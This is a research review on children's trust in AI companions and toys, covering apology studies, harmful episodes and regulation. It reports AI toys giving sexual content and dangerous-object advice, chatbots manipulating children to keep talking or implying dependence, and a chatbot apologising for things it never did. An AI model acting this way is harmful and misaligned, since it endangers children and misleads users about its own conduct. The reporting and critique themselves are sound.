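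Children may say that everything is fine when they don't feel that it is. In 2026, researchers in Germany and Japan reported two experiments in which children aged six to eight watched stories about cartoon shapes, such as a circle that pushed a triangle off a hill. The 80 children in one experiment were more likely to expect the triangle to say "It's all right" if the circle apologised, and they expected it to feel less anger, resentment and desire for revenge. Japanese children expected "It's all right" more often than German children did, with or without an apology, but an apology reduced the anger they expected less than it did for German children.

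The other experiment, with 85 children, suggested that Japanese children also saw a weaker link between the victim's feelings and its facial expression. This difference was not statistically reliable in the apology experiment. The children predicted how a triangle would react and had not been wronged themselves. Still, the results are a reason not to treat a child's polite "that's OK" to a companion as proof that she is no longer upset.

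These children expected victims to be about as forgiving whether the culprit was a friend, a classmate or a stranger. If the same is true when the children themselves are wronged, an AI companion will not get much extra forgiveness by calling itself a friend.

Adults forgive people partly because they expect them to behave better afterwards. Toda, Toda and colleagues (2025), in *Expectations about forgiven versus rejected transgressors among preschoolers*, told 135 Japanese children aged four to six and 45 adults about a child who deliberately broke a friend's tower or tore a friend's picture. The adults thought a forgiven culprit was less likely to do it again than one whose friend had refused to forgive. The children thought both were equally likely to do it again, although five- and six-year-olds expected the forgiven culprit to be friendlier. A five-year-old who forgives her toy therefore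 doesn't necessarily expect it to be right next time.

Children may notice when an apology is empty. In *Boundaries of apologies*, Waddington, Jensen and Köymen (2022) showed 72 British children aged five and six a person who repeatedly caused the same harm and apologised each time. The children trusted this person less if she gave the same reason every time than if she gave different ones, and they most trusted a bystander who had caused no harm. A repeated excuse shows that she has not dealt with the cause. But new excuses can also hide a lack of improvement, and a chatbot can produce them endlessly.

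### A robot that apologised and stayed wrong

None of these experiments measured whether children believed the wrongdoer's next factual claim. Ronfard and Lane measured this with a sticker game and found that an apology had no detectable effect. *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults*, by Flanagan and colleagues, examined the same question with both a person and a machine.

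The researchers played a word game over video calls with 168 US children aged four to seven. Each child's partner, either a woman called Anne or a NAO robot, appeared in prerecorded videos. In each of eight rounds, the child saw an unfamiliar object and three invented names for it. The partner chose a name, the child chose one, and the screen showed whether each was right. The partner was right in the first four rounds and wrong in the last four.

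After each error, the partner reacted in one of three ways. Some partners shook their heads and said, "oops I made a mistake." Others did the same but added, "I am so sorry." The rest gloated, pointing and saying, "ha ha I told you the wrong one." The two partners and three reactions made six groups of 28 children each. A parallel study tested 168 adults.

The table shows how many participants chose the partner's name, as a range across groups. Someone who chose at random would agree with the partner 33% of the time.

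| Round | Partner's record so far | Children who followed | Adults who followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 61–62% | 80–82% |
| 6 | Four right, one wrong | 57–68% | 75–96% |
| 7 | Four right, two wrong | 25–43% (gloating woman 7%) | 39–64% |
| 8 | Four right, three wrong | 18–25% (gloating woman 11%) | 32–46% |

Most children still followed a partner who had been wrong once. This was reasonable, since the rule of succession gives a partner with four correct answers and one error a 71% chance of being right next time. That chance is still 63% after two errors and 56% after three, but by then most groups of children followed the partner no more often than they would have by choosing at random.

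The children's caution makes sense if they suspected that the partner had changed. Two errors in a row after four correct answers suggested, correctly in this game, that the earlier record no longer applied. The rule of succession doesn't account for such a change.

Only the gloating woman lost so much trust that children followed her less often than chance. Just 2 of 28 children chose her name in round 7, and 3 of 28 in round 8. Children did not follow the gloating robot reliably less often than chance. But when results for the woman and the robot were combined, children were less likely in round 7 to follow a partner who gloated than one who admitted a mistake, with or without an apology. Adults recognised the malice too, but it made no reliable difference to whether they followed the partner.

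Older children were less likely to follow their partner even while it was still right, and each additional year of age reduced the odds by about a quarter. After the errors began, each year cut the odds by about half if the partner was a robot that only admitted its mistakes or a woman who apologised. There was no such decline with age for the robot that apologised. Among six- and seven-year-olds, the odds of following that robot were 3.34 times the odds of following the apologising woman.

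If 25% of the older children followed the woman, for example, this ratio would mean that about 53% followed the robot. The estimate is very uncertain, though. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.09 to 10.20, so in the same example the share who followed the robot could be anywhere from 27% to 77%.

Flanagan and colleagues suggest that older children may see a person's apology as good manners but take a robot's as sincere, because they don't expect machines to apologise. They add that children might even hear the robot's apology as a promise not to repeat the mistake. If so, the robot broke that promise by repeating the mistake in every remaining round.

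The result needs replication before anyone designs a product around it. Flanagan and colleagues had planned to compare the groups separately in each round. They decided later on their main analyses, which followed children across rounds, and they describe these as exploratory. Each group probably included only about 14 older children. The difference they found was between an apologising robot and an apologising woman. They report no significant difference in older children's trust between a robot that apologised and one that only admitted the mistake, which is the comparison a designer would need.

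If the apology did prolong some children's trust in the robot, it made that trust less calibrated. In the last four rounds, the game counted any name except the robot partner's as correct, so a child who followed the apologising robot was certain to lose the round and would have won it by choosing either of the other names.

*Can You Help Me* (Flanagan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that 100 children trusted a robot more if it asked for help with a problem than if it only disclosed the problem. If the robot was emotional, asking for help also made them feel closer to it. Asking for help can be useful, for example when a robot needs a child to repeat something it misheard. But it is not evidence that the robot's next answer will be better, so it could cause overtrust in the same way as an apology.

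Children may also withdraw from a failing robot without thinking worse of it. In *Calling for Backup* (2026), a robot failed to understand children three times in a row. The children rephrased their requests, became more emotional, and sometimes ignored the robot or went to find an adult. Yet the errors did not affect how they perceived it. Only asking children for their opinion of the robot would therefore miss how frustrating it was to use.

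### How adults respond to a machine's repairs

Research on *trust repair*, which is what a source does to regain trust after a failure, has compared several strategies in adults. After the mistake about spiders, a companion could apologise ("I'm sorry"), deny the mistake ("I never said that"), explain it ("I mixed up spiders and insects"), promise to improve ("I'll get the next one right") or compensate the girl by helping her redo the worksheet.

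Compensation worked best in *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025), an online experiment in which a robot repeatedly let people down during a joint task. It increased people's trust and their willingness to work with the robot again, and reduced their discomfort. This resembles the result with the cup towers, where only practical help made children feel better. In *Would You Trust Me Now* (2025), denial made people more uncomfortable than either an apology or compensation did, whether the robot had failed in competence or in integrity.

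An explanation can repair trust, but how well depends on what it reveals. In *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025), a partner led people into a hazard. When the partner explained that it had failed to detect the threat, people recovered their trust in its ability, goodwill and integrity. When it explained that it had chosen the fastest route despite knowing the risk, they recovered only their trust in its ability. The results were the same for human and robot partners. An honest explanation should sometimes leave people suspicious, because it may reveal that the partner was willing to endanger them.

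Promises are risky because the machine may fail again. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026) reviews one experiment in which a robot's promise to improve increased trust more than an explanation did. In another, by Nesset and colleagues, people lost more trust when a robot made a promise and then failed again than when it had said nothing about the first failure.

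Verbal repairs also work less well as failures accumulate. According to *When Robots Say No* (2025), Esterwood and Robert tested apologies, denials, promises and explanations after repeated failures, and none restored trust to its original level. The robot may have failed again too soon for trust to recover. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) similarly reports that apologies, explanations and promises become less effective with repeated failures.

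In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), 90% of adults were willing to give a robot another try after one failure, but only 63% after two. The robot's expressive apology made people feel better about the interaction but only partly restored their belief that it was reliable. Adults, like the children with the cup towers, can respond warmly to an apology without being fully satisfied by it.

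Tabatabaei and colleagues studied repeated failures by having 54 people each solve six shape puzzles with a robot arm, which failed in the second, fourth and sixth. It froze while holding a piece, put a piece in the wrong place or failed to grip one. Some people saw the same failure three times, while others saw three different ones. The robot either ignored the failure, said vaguely that something might have gone wrong and apologised, or apologised and explained what had happened. When it explained a misplaced or dropped piece, it also corrected the mistake.

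People rated the robot higher when it showed any awareness of its failures, especially if it had misplaced or dropped a piece. They also lost less trust when the same failure recurred than when the failures varied. This is compatible with Waddington and colleagues' finding that children distrusted someone who kept giving the same reason for the same harm, because all the children in that study saw a repeated harm and only the reasons varied. A fault is easier to plan around when it is familiar, but hearing the same excuse for it each time suggests that nobody is fixing it.

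Adults seem to prefer chatbot apologies that contain some information. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) asked 162 adults to choose between apologies in invented conversations. A *rote* apology was just "I'm sorry", an *explanatory* one gave the cause of the error, and an *empathic* one acknowledged how the error might have affected the user. After each apology, the chatbot gave a correct or more suitable answer.

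People generally preferred explanatory apologies. They favoured empathic ones when the chatbot had made a biased suggestion, such as recommending nursing or teaching to a woman interested in problem-solving. They had no clear preference when the chatbot had invented a research paper. People were choosing between scripts in which the repair always succeeded, so their choices do not show which apology would make them believe a chatbot's next answer, or whether they should believe it.

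### A chatbot that corrects itself

Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, tested trust repair in a live conversation with a social chatbot. They recruited 120 adults, with an average age of 31, to talk for about 15 minutes with a chatbot called Drew, which asked about their day, chatted about food and said its favourite cuisine was Italian. Drew then made a false statement about health, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron.

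After more small talk, participants received a correction either from Drew itself, from an "expert" chatbot called Dr. Kerry, or from a webpage. They used seven-point scales to rate their belief in the false statement before and after the correction, and their opinion of Drew at the end.

| Who corrected the error | Fall in belief in the error | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
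| Drew | 2.79 | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Dr. Kerry | 3.00 | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| Webpage | 2.61 | 4.76 | 4.78 |

All three corrections reduced the false belief by about the same amount, but people thought better of Drew when it corrected itself. Some saw this as a sign of honesty. But one person who heard about the error from Dr. Kerry thought Drew had been "super friendly to cover up the fact that they wanted to lie". Warmth can evidently make an error look worse when someone else exposes it.

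Sen and Lee conclude that only self-correction repaired the error without damaging Drew's credibility. Their experiment does not quite show this, because they did not measure trust in Drew before the error and had no group that heard the error uncorrected and no group that heard no error. The ratings could mean that self-correction prevented any loss of trust or only limited it. Their statistics also appear to cover only 102 of the 120 participants.

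It is also unclear whether the extra trust was justified. Sen and Lee had written both the error and the correction into Drew's script, so Drew had not discovered anything, but participants had no way to know this. One concluded that it "learns and updates his sources when he is wrong", and another became more confident in its other statements. A real system that can find its own errors does deserve more trust than one that can't.

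Among people who heard Drew correct itself, those who had disclosed more about themselves tended to change their belief more. The correlation was 0.38, so disclosure was associated with about 15% of the variation in belief change. The other two groups showed no such pattern. Sen and Lee recommend that designers build rapport, partly because it can make later corrections more effective. This advice carries a risk for a companion used by children, because a bond that makes corrections more persuasive may also make uncorrected errors more persuasive.

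Whatever its effect on trust, self-correction has the practical advantage of reaching the child in the same place as the mistake, whereas a notice on the company's website probably won't reach her. But the companion has to detect the mistake first, which may not happen until the child has handed in her homework. It could still correct the answer the next time she opens it, but only if it keeps a record of earlier conversations.

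### Whether a companion should apologise

A companion that says "I'm sorry" may be dishonest, because it may be expressing a feeling it does not have. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025), in *Chatbot apologies*, argue that chatbots produce the wording of apologies because they echo the kinds of things people say, and that there are reasons to doubt they can apologise at all. To explain what may be missing, Ashktorab and colleagues, who include all three of these philosophers, list twelve features that the philosopher Nick Smith finds in the fullest kind of apology, including accepting responsibility, committing to reform, and feeling sorrow or guilt.

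*ChatGPT will apologize for anything*, a post on the blog AI Weirdness, describes how the blog's author blamed ChatGPT for advising a company to hire a giraffe as its chief executive. ChatGPT apologised, although it had never given this advice. Newer models may be harder to trick, but if a system will apologise for something it did not do, its apology is not evidence that it has reviewed its conduct.

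A machine's "sorry" does not necessarily deceive. Callers who hear a recorded apology for a delay know that the recording feels no regret. In reply to the worry that chatbots cannot apologise, Ashktorab and colleagues suggest that a chatbot's words could count as "quasi-apologies", words that would be an apology if a person said them sincerely. Whatever the words are called, whether they mislead a listener depends on what that listener believes.

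Young children are more likely than adults to be misled by an AI companion's apology. In Ashktorab and colleagues' study, about two-thirds of the adults' comments on whether chatbots have humanlike minds stressed that chatbots lack qualities such as emotions or consciousness. Most of the five- and six-year-olds who met Fluffo, the animated red panda, thought it had emotions. By five, children understand that an apology expresses remorse, and in Smith and Harris's experiment, an apology made children feel better because it gave the impression of remorse. If a companion's apology comforts a child in the same way, it does so by leading her to believe that the companion feels remorse, which is probably false.

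There are fair reasons to let an AI companion say a brief "Sorry, that was wrong" after an error. "Sorry" is a convention as well as an expression of feeling, children learn manners from the voices around them, and four-year-olds may not recognise an attempt to make amends without the word. These reasons do not justify "I feel terrible about your worksheet", which adds a claim about feelings without teaching manners or helping with the homework.

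A companion could instead say, "I was wrong. Spiders have eight legs, not six. If you wrote six on your worksheet, let's change it." This admits the error, corrects it and offers practical help. Restitution was the only response that made the children with the ruined towers feel better, compensation worked best for adults, and Drew's correction reduced people's false beliefs. These findings give good reason to think that, for a factual error, such a response would have most of the benefits of an apology, but no experiment has compared the two directly in children. The experiment with the robot that said "oops I made a mistake" did not test this alternative, because the robot never gave the right name or helped the child find it.

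Correcting the mistake may not be enough if the girl is upset because her classmates laughed at her answer. The companion can acknowledge this without claiming to share her feelings, for instance by saying, "You trusted my answer and people laughed at you for it. That sounds horrible." She may still want an apology, and a parent or the company's staff could give her a real one.

An AI companion that admits error quickly can mislead a child. If a child insists that spiders have six legs and the companion replies, "You're right, I'm sorry", it has replaced a true answer with a false one and rewarded the child for being wrong. A companion should therefore check an objection before accepting it. It could say, "I still think it's eight. Shall we count the legs in a photograph?" This is less flattering than an apology, but the child will learn more from it.

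The main problem with repairing trust without improving the companion is that the child trusts it more even though it is no more trustworthy. Sometimes this helps, because an apology can persuade a child not to give up a good companion over a single mistake. But the same apology will also persuade her to stay with a companion that is usually wrong. Because good and bad companions can apologise equally well, an apology doesn't help her tell them apart.

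A toy that corrects an error without being asked can help a child judge whether it is reliable. As a simplified example, suppose again that good toys are wrong 5% of the time and bad ones 50%, so that after a wrong first answer the chance that hers is good is only about 9%. If both kinds always apologise, an apology leaves this figure unchanged. But if good toys correct 60% of their errors without prompting and bad toys only 10%, a correction raises the chance that hers is good to about 38%, while no correction lowers it to about 4%. She also needs some way to confirm that the correction is true, since a bad toy could replace one wrong answer with another.

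This gives companies a reason to work on detecting errors before they work on the wording of apologies. An explanation is most useful when the child can learn from it where the same problem is likely to occur. If it is true, "I often make mistakes when I count things in pictures" gives the child a reason to be careful with the next picture, whereas "I got confused" could apply to any mistake. A companion should not promise to do better unless someone has changed the system and tested the change.

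A companion that keeps making the same kind of error should change what it does rather than apologise again. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* recommends that after repeated errors, even just two, a robot should check its work, ask a person to confirm it or pass the task to a safer alternative. A companion that has miscounted legs in two photographs could stop answering that kind of question and suggest that the child count them with an adult. The child might then trust it less about pictures, with good reason.

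## Harmful episodes and whether trust should be restored

Some conversations with AI companions do harm that a correction can't undo. In a *harmful episode*, a companion exposes a child to dangerous, sexual, frightening or manipulative content, or responds badly to the child's distress. It is then unclear whether the child should trust the companion again, and who should decide.

Most of the evidence about harmful episodes comes from adults who tested toys sold for children as young as three, and from a survey of 10- to 17-year-olds about chatbots. None of this research measured a child's trust before and after a real episode. Researchers could not ethically cause one, so a study would have to follow children who had already been through one.

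### What testers found and what children report

The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested seven talking toys for its 2026 report on toy safety. Two of them, the GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, gave sexually explicit answers and told testers where to find dangerous objects around the house, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). Their safety filters became less reliable as the conversations went on, so a parent who tries out such a toy for five minutes will probably see the filters when they are most reliable.

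*AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that in tests NBC News published in November 2026, a plush cat advertised for children aged three and up described historical atrocities, including sexual violence, in graphic detail. Other toys switched from English to Mandarin without warning or struggled to spell "apple". Walmart, Target and Macy's agreed to remove the cat from their online shops, but Amazon was still selling it when Tangermann wrote. *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* (Belsky, 2026) reports that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's also withdrew toys that a watchdog had flagged.

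These tests show what a toy can say, but not how often a child will hear it. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated the overall risk of AI toys as unacceptable after testing three of them. Carley's *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales* (2026) reports that more than a quarter of the responses were unsuitable for children. Testers choose their questions to find faults, so a child who mostly holds tea parties with her toy would probably get a much smaller share of bad answers. But she might also raise a subject that no tester thought of.

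In *Talking to machines* (Herbert, Lister and colleagues, 2026), Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, surveyed 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 in February and early March 2026. Of the 1,539 who had ever used an AI assistant or companion, 20% reported at least one potentially inappropriate or harmful interaction. These figures rely on what children remembered from ordinary use, and nobody checked what the chatbots had actually said.

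| What the chatbot had done at least once | Share of users |
|---|---|
| Tried to control the child in some way | 13% |
| Said mean or unfair things about a group of people | 9% |
| Gave harmful advice | 6% |
| Bullied or insulted the child | 6% |
| Shared sexual or nude images, or took part in sexual chat | 7% of those aged 13 to 17 |

The largest category includes some fairly mild behaviour. The most common was trying to keep children talking when they wanted to stop (8%), and some children may have counted the follow-up questions that many chatbots add to their answers. It is harder to find an innocent explanation for a chatbot suggesting that only it really understands a child (5%), or that the child wouldn't be okay without it (4%). The researchers also don't know whether the teenagers had asked for the sexual content.

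The overall figure could be too high or too low. Herbert and colleagues recruited families through an online panel, which may not represent the country, and reached each child through a parent. A child who hides an AI companion from her parents might not mention it in a survey they agreed to.

The regulator also has evidence from companies about how companions respond to distress. It sent formal notices to the companies behind four of the most popular AI companions in Australia, and found that three of the companions did not direct users to help when they detected self-harm in what a user wrote.

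The best-known cases are allegations. The advocacy group Children Now's fact sheet *SB 867* (2026) describes a lawsuit by the mother of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide after forming a close relationship with a chatbot. A statement from the office of California State Senator Steve Padilla describes ChatGPT's role in the death of the teenager Adam Raine as alleged. These claims justify investigation, but they do not establish what caused either death.

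### Four kinds of recovery

Suppose a talking rabbit gives a seven-year-old unsafe instructions that frighten her, and a month later someone says that things have recovered. This could mean any of four things, each of which can happen without the others.

| What has recovered | What it means | How it could happen alone |
|---|---|---|
| The child's wellbeing | She sleeps normally and has stopped worrying about what the rabbit said | Her father talks it through with her and throws the rabbit away |
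| The product | The rabbit no longer gives such answers | The company fixes the fault but tells nobody, and she is still frightened of the rabbit |
| Warranted trust | The family trusts the rabbit as far as it deserves, for good reasons | They trust its recorded stories, which were never faulty, but not its chat, and she is still too upset to play with it |
| The relationship | She talks to the rabbit every day again | She misses it and goes back to it, although it is unrepaired and still makes her uneasy |

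PIRG's tests of an AI toy show how a repair can succeed or fail without the family seeing it. In 2025, Daily Voice reports, PIRG found that the teddy bear Kumma would talk at length about sex and tell users where to find dangerous objects. Its maker, FoloToy, temporarily suspended sales of its AI toys. When PIRG tested Kumma again in 2026, the bear cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. This is good evidence that the toy was repaired, at least for the subjects PIRG tried, but the tests did not examine the wellbeing of children who had talked with the earlier version.

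Alilo also responded to the 2025 tests, telling NBC News that December that it was conducting "a rigorous and detailed review". Yet its bunny gave PIRG's testers sexually explicit answers again in 2026. A child who kept playing with it in the meantime would have resumed the relationship even though the problem had not been fixed.

A company can easily mistake a recovery in use for a recovery in the child, because it can see how often children use its product but not how they sleep. If the seven-year-old's daily conversations return to their old length, the company's figures will look healthy, even if the rabbit was never repaired and she went back to it because she was lonely.

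### Who should win back the child's trust

After a harmful episode, a child cannot check that the companion is now safe in the way she can check a corrected fact about spiders.

A child can learn very little from her own experience about whether a toy that gave a harmful answer has been repaired. Suppose that an unrepaired toy gives a harmful answer in one long conversation out of 200, and that a repaired toy never does. A child who has one long conversation a day for 30 days has an 86% chance of getting no harmful answers from an unrepaired toy. If she initially thought there was a 50% chance that the toy had been repaired, a month without trouble should raise that probability only to about 54%. She would learn even less from short conversations if the toy's filters fail mainly in long ones.

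The seller also gains if the child goes back to the companion. Common Sense Media concludes that AI toys create emotional attachment through deliberate design features. PIRG's *Trouble in Toyland 2025* found that two toys sometimes discouraged testers from leaving (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025, quoted in FlowingData, 2025).

Children may also forgive too readily, as some may have done with the robot that apologised but stayed wrong. By contrast, the University of Washington's *Curiosity, frustration and antipathy* (2026) describes eight children who were curious about AI toys until communication broke down, then called them "ugly" and "evil" and joked about throwing them in the ocean. But these children were playing in a group with toys that had failed to communicate, which is very different from being alone with a beloved toy that has said something frightening.

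The evidence for this worry is therefore weak, but the case against letting the companion win back trust does not depend on that worry. Even a child who is slow to forgive learns nothing about the companion's safety when it persuades her to trust it. The companion can still admit that it gave a harmful answer, but it should not tell the child that it is safe now, ask her to trust it again or say that it has missed her.

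One objection is that a child who learns only distrust may stop looking for help. In the Australian survey, 22% of users had talked to an AI about their feelings or problems, and 20% had asked it about mental health or wellbeing. Among those with a diagnosed mental health condition, the figures were 35% and 39%. If such a child confides a worry and gets a cruel or dangerous reply, she may conclude that she was wrong to confide at all.

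This is a serious risk, but a plea from the companion would not reduce it much. An adult can separate the two lessons by telling the child that the app gave her a bad answer and that she was right to tell someone about her worry. She also needs to know whom she can talk to next time, whether or not she uses the app again.

### When a companion disappears

Taking a companion away instead of restoring trust in it can also hurt a child. The US company Embodied sold Moxie, a tabletop robot companion for young children, for about $800. In December 2024, Embodied announced that it was closing because an investment had fallen through. Moxie depended on the company's servers, so families learned that their child's robot would soon stop responding. Embodied provided a letter to help parents explain this, and some parents posted videos of their children crying. The company later offered software that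 technically skilled owners could use to keep the robot running.

Moxie had not harmed these children, so their distress came from the loss itself. Videos of the most upset children suggest that a child may grieve for a companion even when removing it is the right decision, but they can't show how common such distress was or how long it lasted.

Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, gave more notice. It announced on 29 October 2025 that people under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. Until then, it limited them to two hours of chat a day and planned to lower that limit. It kept other features for them, such as tools for making stories and videos. Four weeks gives teenagers time to say goodbye and find someone else to talk to, but it also prolongs their use of a feature the company has decided they should not have.

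How quickly to withdraw a companion should therefore depend on what is wrong with it. If a plush rabbit tells a three-year-old where to find dangerous objects, its chat should stop that day, though she may be able to keep the rabbit without working electronics. If a teenager's companion only takes up too much of her time, it can be withdrawn gradually. Neither Moxie's closure nor Character.AI's withdrawal was an experiment, so they can't show how much a gradual ending helps.

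Withdrawing a companion may also just move the conversation elsewhere. Half of the Australian children who had used general AI assistants had used them for personal or social purposes, so a teenager who loses her companion could easily turn to one of these. A version made for her age is not necessarily safe. In October 2026, ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* reported that the watchdog Common Sense Media had found that ChatGPT for Teens posed an "unacceptable risk". *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that the watchdog found the chatbot failed in five key areas.

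### What to do after a harmful episode

A reasonable response to the rabbit's unsafe instructions would have six steps: stop the conversation, say plainly what was wrong, bring in an adult, preserve the record, fix and retest the product, and let the adult and child decide what happens next. None of the research described here tested these steps on children after a real harmful episode. The evidence for them is indirect and is strongest for retesting.

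As soon as the rabbit's software detects the unsafe answer, it should end the conversation and keep chat off until an adult turns it back on. Just changing the subject would be risky, because the filters in PIRG's tests weakened as conversations continued. Kumma's improvement shows that a toy can cut off inappropriate talk, although PIRG did not test how children feel when it does.

If a teenager has just written that she wants to hurt herself, a chatbot that goes silent may leave her alone when she needs help. The chatbot should stop producing anything harmful but keep responding while it helps her reach a crisis line or someone she trusts.

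The seven-year-old then needs to hear what was wrong, in words she understands. The rabbit could say, "What I told you was unsafe. Please don't do it. You're not in trouble, and a grown-up needs to know about this." It should not repeat the details or promise that the problem will never happen again. The chatbot Drew reduced adults' false beliefs by correcting itself, but a frightened child may respond differently. The rabbit also can't admit a problem its software missed. If the company discovers the problem later, it will have to tell her parents, who can explain it to her.

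The company should not rely on the child to tell an adult. In the Australian survey, 717 children said an AI had made them feel something negative. Of these, 63% had told a real person at least some of the times it happened, but only 6% had done so every time. Teenagers were less likely than 10- to 12-year-olds to have told anyone (59% versus 73%). The most common negative feeling was confusion, so these figures don't show how many children would report something sexual or frightening, which embarrassment might make harder to do.

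A toy also has to do more than mention adults. The Atlanta television station WSB-TV found that some toys talked to testers about potentially risky topics while saying that a trusted adult might explain them better. An adult has to receive a message, and it should reveal no more than necessary. Among the 86 sexually diverse teenagers in the survey who had used these tools, 26% had told an AI about their sexuality, and 31% had had a potentially harmful interaction, compared with 16% of their straight peers. If a company sent the whole conversation to a sexually diverse teenager's parents, it might disclose her sexuality along with the harm. The company could instead send an alert that gives only the type of incident and its urgency. A child who is afraid of her parents needs a way to reach another adult or a helpline.

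Someone should also save the relevant part of the conversation, with the date and software version, before anyone deletes it. A chatbot may answer the same question differently next time, so without a record, engineers might not be able to find the fault and the company could more easily deny it. The child doesn't need to keep seeing the conversation, and the company should limit who can read it. The reasons for this step are practical, since none of the studies tested whether keeping records improves outcomes for children.

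Children can't be expected to start this process themselves if they don't know how. In the survey, 52% of users were unsure whether their AI tools had a way to report upsetting content, and another 16% said none of their tools did. Even among children who had experienced a potentially harmful interaction, only half knew that at least one of their tools had a reporting option.

After fixing a fault, the company should have someone independent try to reproduce it, in long conversations as well as short ones. Alilo and FoloToy both responded to PIRG's first round of tests, but a family reading only their statements could not have known that in the second round, the next year, FoloToy's Kumma would do better and Alilo's bunny would fail again. The company should publish the results, including any problems that remain.

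The family can then decide whether to use the rabbit again. A parent will have to decide for a four-year-old, but a fifteen-year-old whom nobody consults can install another app the same evening. A good retest result would give the family a reason to trust the rabbit, but the girl might still not want it back. The company should offer a refund and not send her messages urging her to return.

If she wants it back, the family could start with short sessions while an adult is in the room. SAN's *Dangerous imported AI toys on the market this holiday season* reports that none of the toys in PIRG's 2025 tests let parents restrict how long a child used it, so parents may have to enforce the limit themselves. This last step is based on judgment about families rather than on experiments, but it leaves the decision to people who have no financial interest in the answer.

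### New laws on toys and chatbots

California's *Senate Bill No. 867* (California Legislature, 2026) became law on 10 September 2026. It imposes a four-year moratorium on making and selling toys with AI chatbots for children under 16 (Office of Senator Steve Padilla, *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk*). The moratorium starts on 1 January 2027. *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (toynews-online.biz, 2026) gives the start date as 1 January, which is consistent with the end date of 1 January 2031 in an earlier version of the bill (Senate Committee on Appropriations, *SB 867 (Padilla)*, 2026). That version relied on civil lawsuits for enforcement.

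Supporters included the American Academy of Pediatrics in California, according to the California Assembly's analysis. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) objected that the bill was too broad and would deny children technology that might benefit them. In PIRG's tests, Kumma improved and the bunny did not. A moratorium treats both toys the same, so it gives companies little reward for repairs that work. But a few tests can't show that even the better toys are safe for years of daily use, and toddlers can't protect themselves while researchers study the risks.

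The age limit may be difficult to enforce. A coalition of more than 155 child safety groups and experts found over 50 AI toys on Amazon's US site, according to Daily Voice. Many of the listings promoted the toys for children as young as three but gave an age range of 16 to 18.

A second California law, signed the same day, covers chatbots that children use on phones and computers. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law sets time limits for minors and requires safety plans and built-in mental health resources. If a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, its operator must alert the child's parents, and a company that fails to act could be held legally liable.

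This makes bringing in an adult a legal requirement, at least for one kind of emergency. It could also make some teenagers less willing to confide in a chatbot. A teenager who learns of the rule only when her mother comes to check on her may feel betrayed, so the chatbot should explain the rule before she starts to confide in it.

A 2025 California law already requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300 (Padilla)*. Operators must also publish details of the procedure, according to the California Legislature's *SB 1119 (Padilla)*. Starting in July 2027, they must report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they have made. Because this count covers only the times a safeguard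 worked, it leaves out cases where a chatbot missed a child's distress or made it worse.

Australia's online safety codes and standards address children's difficulty in finding a way to report. Herbert and colleagues explain that these rules require services to provide clear ways to report problems and seek help. Since 9 March 2026, AI services must also take steps to keep under-18s away from sexually explicit, highly violent and self-harm material. The survey ended five days before that rule took effect, so its figures can serve as a baseline but can't show whether the rule works.

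A ban on sales does not address the toys children already own. In November 2026, the coalition asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling chatbot toys until independent tests show they are safe, to warn families who had already bought one, and to offer refunds. In the statements that Daily Voice quotes, Amazon said it required sellers to follow the law and eBay said it continually evaluated its policies, but neither company promised a warning or a refund.

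## Measuring whether a child's trust fits the system

A survey showing that nine in ten children who use a repaired AI companion trust it would be good news only if the companion deserved their trust. Researchers therefore have to measure both the children's trust and the companion's trustworthiness, but existing tools mostly measure one or the other. Questionnaires record what children say about AI, while benchmarks score how chatbots reply to simulated children. Nobody seems to have tracked real children's trust in a current chatbot as its accuracy fell and then recovered.

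### Three children and one companion

Suppose a companion answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Three children hear every answer and say which ones they believe.

| Child | True answers accepted (of 80) | False answers accepted (of 20) | All answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 (90%) | 18 (90%) | 90 | 0 |
| B | 72 (90%) | 6 (30%) | 78 | 0.60 |
| C | 64 (80%) | 16 (80%) | 80 | 0 |

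*Discrimination* is the share of true answers a child accepts minus the share of false answers she accepts. A child who accepts every true answer and no false ones scores 1, and a child who accepts both kinds equally often scores 0.

A has the highest trust score but believed 18 false answers. C was as likely to believe a wrong answer as a right one, but looks perfectly calibrated because C accepted 80% of the answers and the companion is right 80% of the time. C judged only 68 of the 100 answers correctly (64 true answers accepted and 4 false ones rejected), whereas believing every answer would have given 80 correct judgments. Only B could tell true answers from false ones, and B judged 86 correctly despite trusting the companion least.

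In *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023) recommend measuring how well people tell true content from false. A lesson that makes children suspicious of everything will reduce their belief in falsehoods, so it would look successful in a study that tested only falsehoods.

Discrimination has limits as a measure. B must have had something to go on, such as knowledge of the subject or a companion that sounded less sure when it was likely to be wrong. A child who knows nothing about the subject can't expect to score above 0 if the companion always sounds sure, and the remedy is to improve the companion. Children who respond differently can also get the same score. A child who accepts 60% of true answers and no false ones scores 0.60, like B, but misses much of what the companion could teach her. Researchers should therefore report the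 acceptance rates for both true and false answers.

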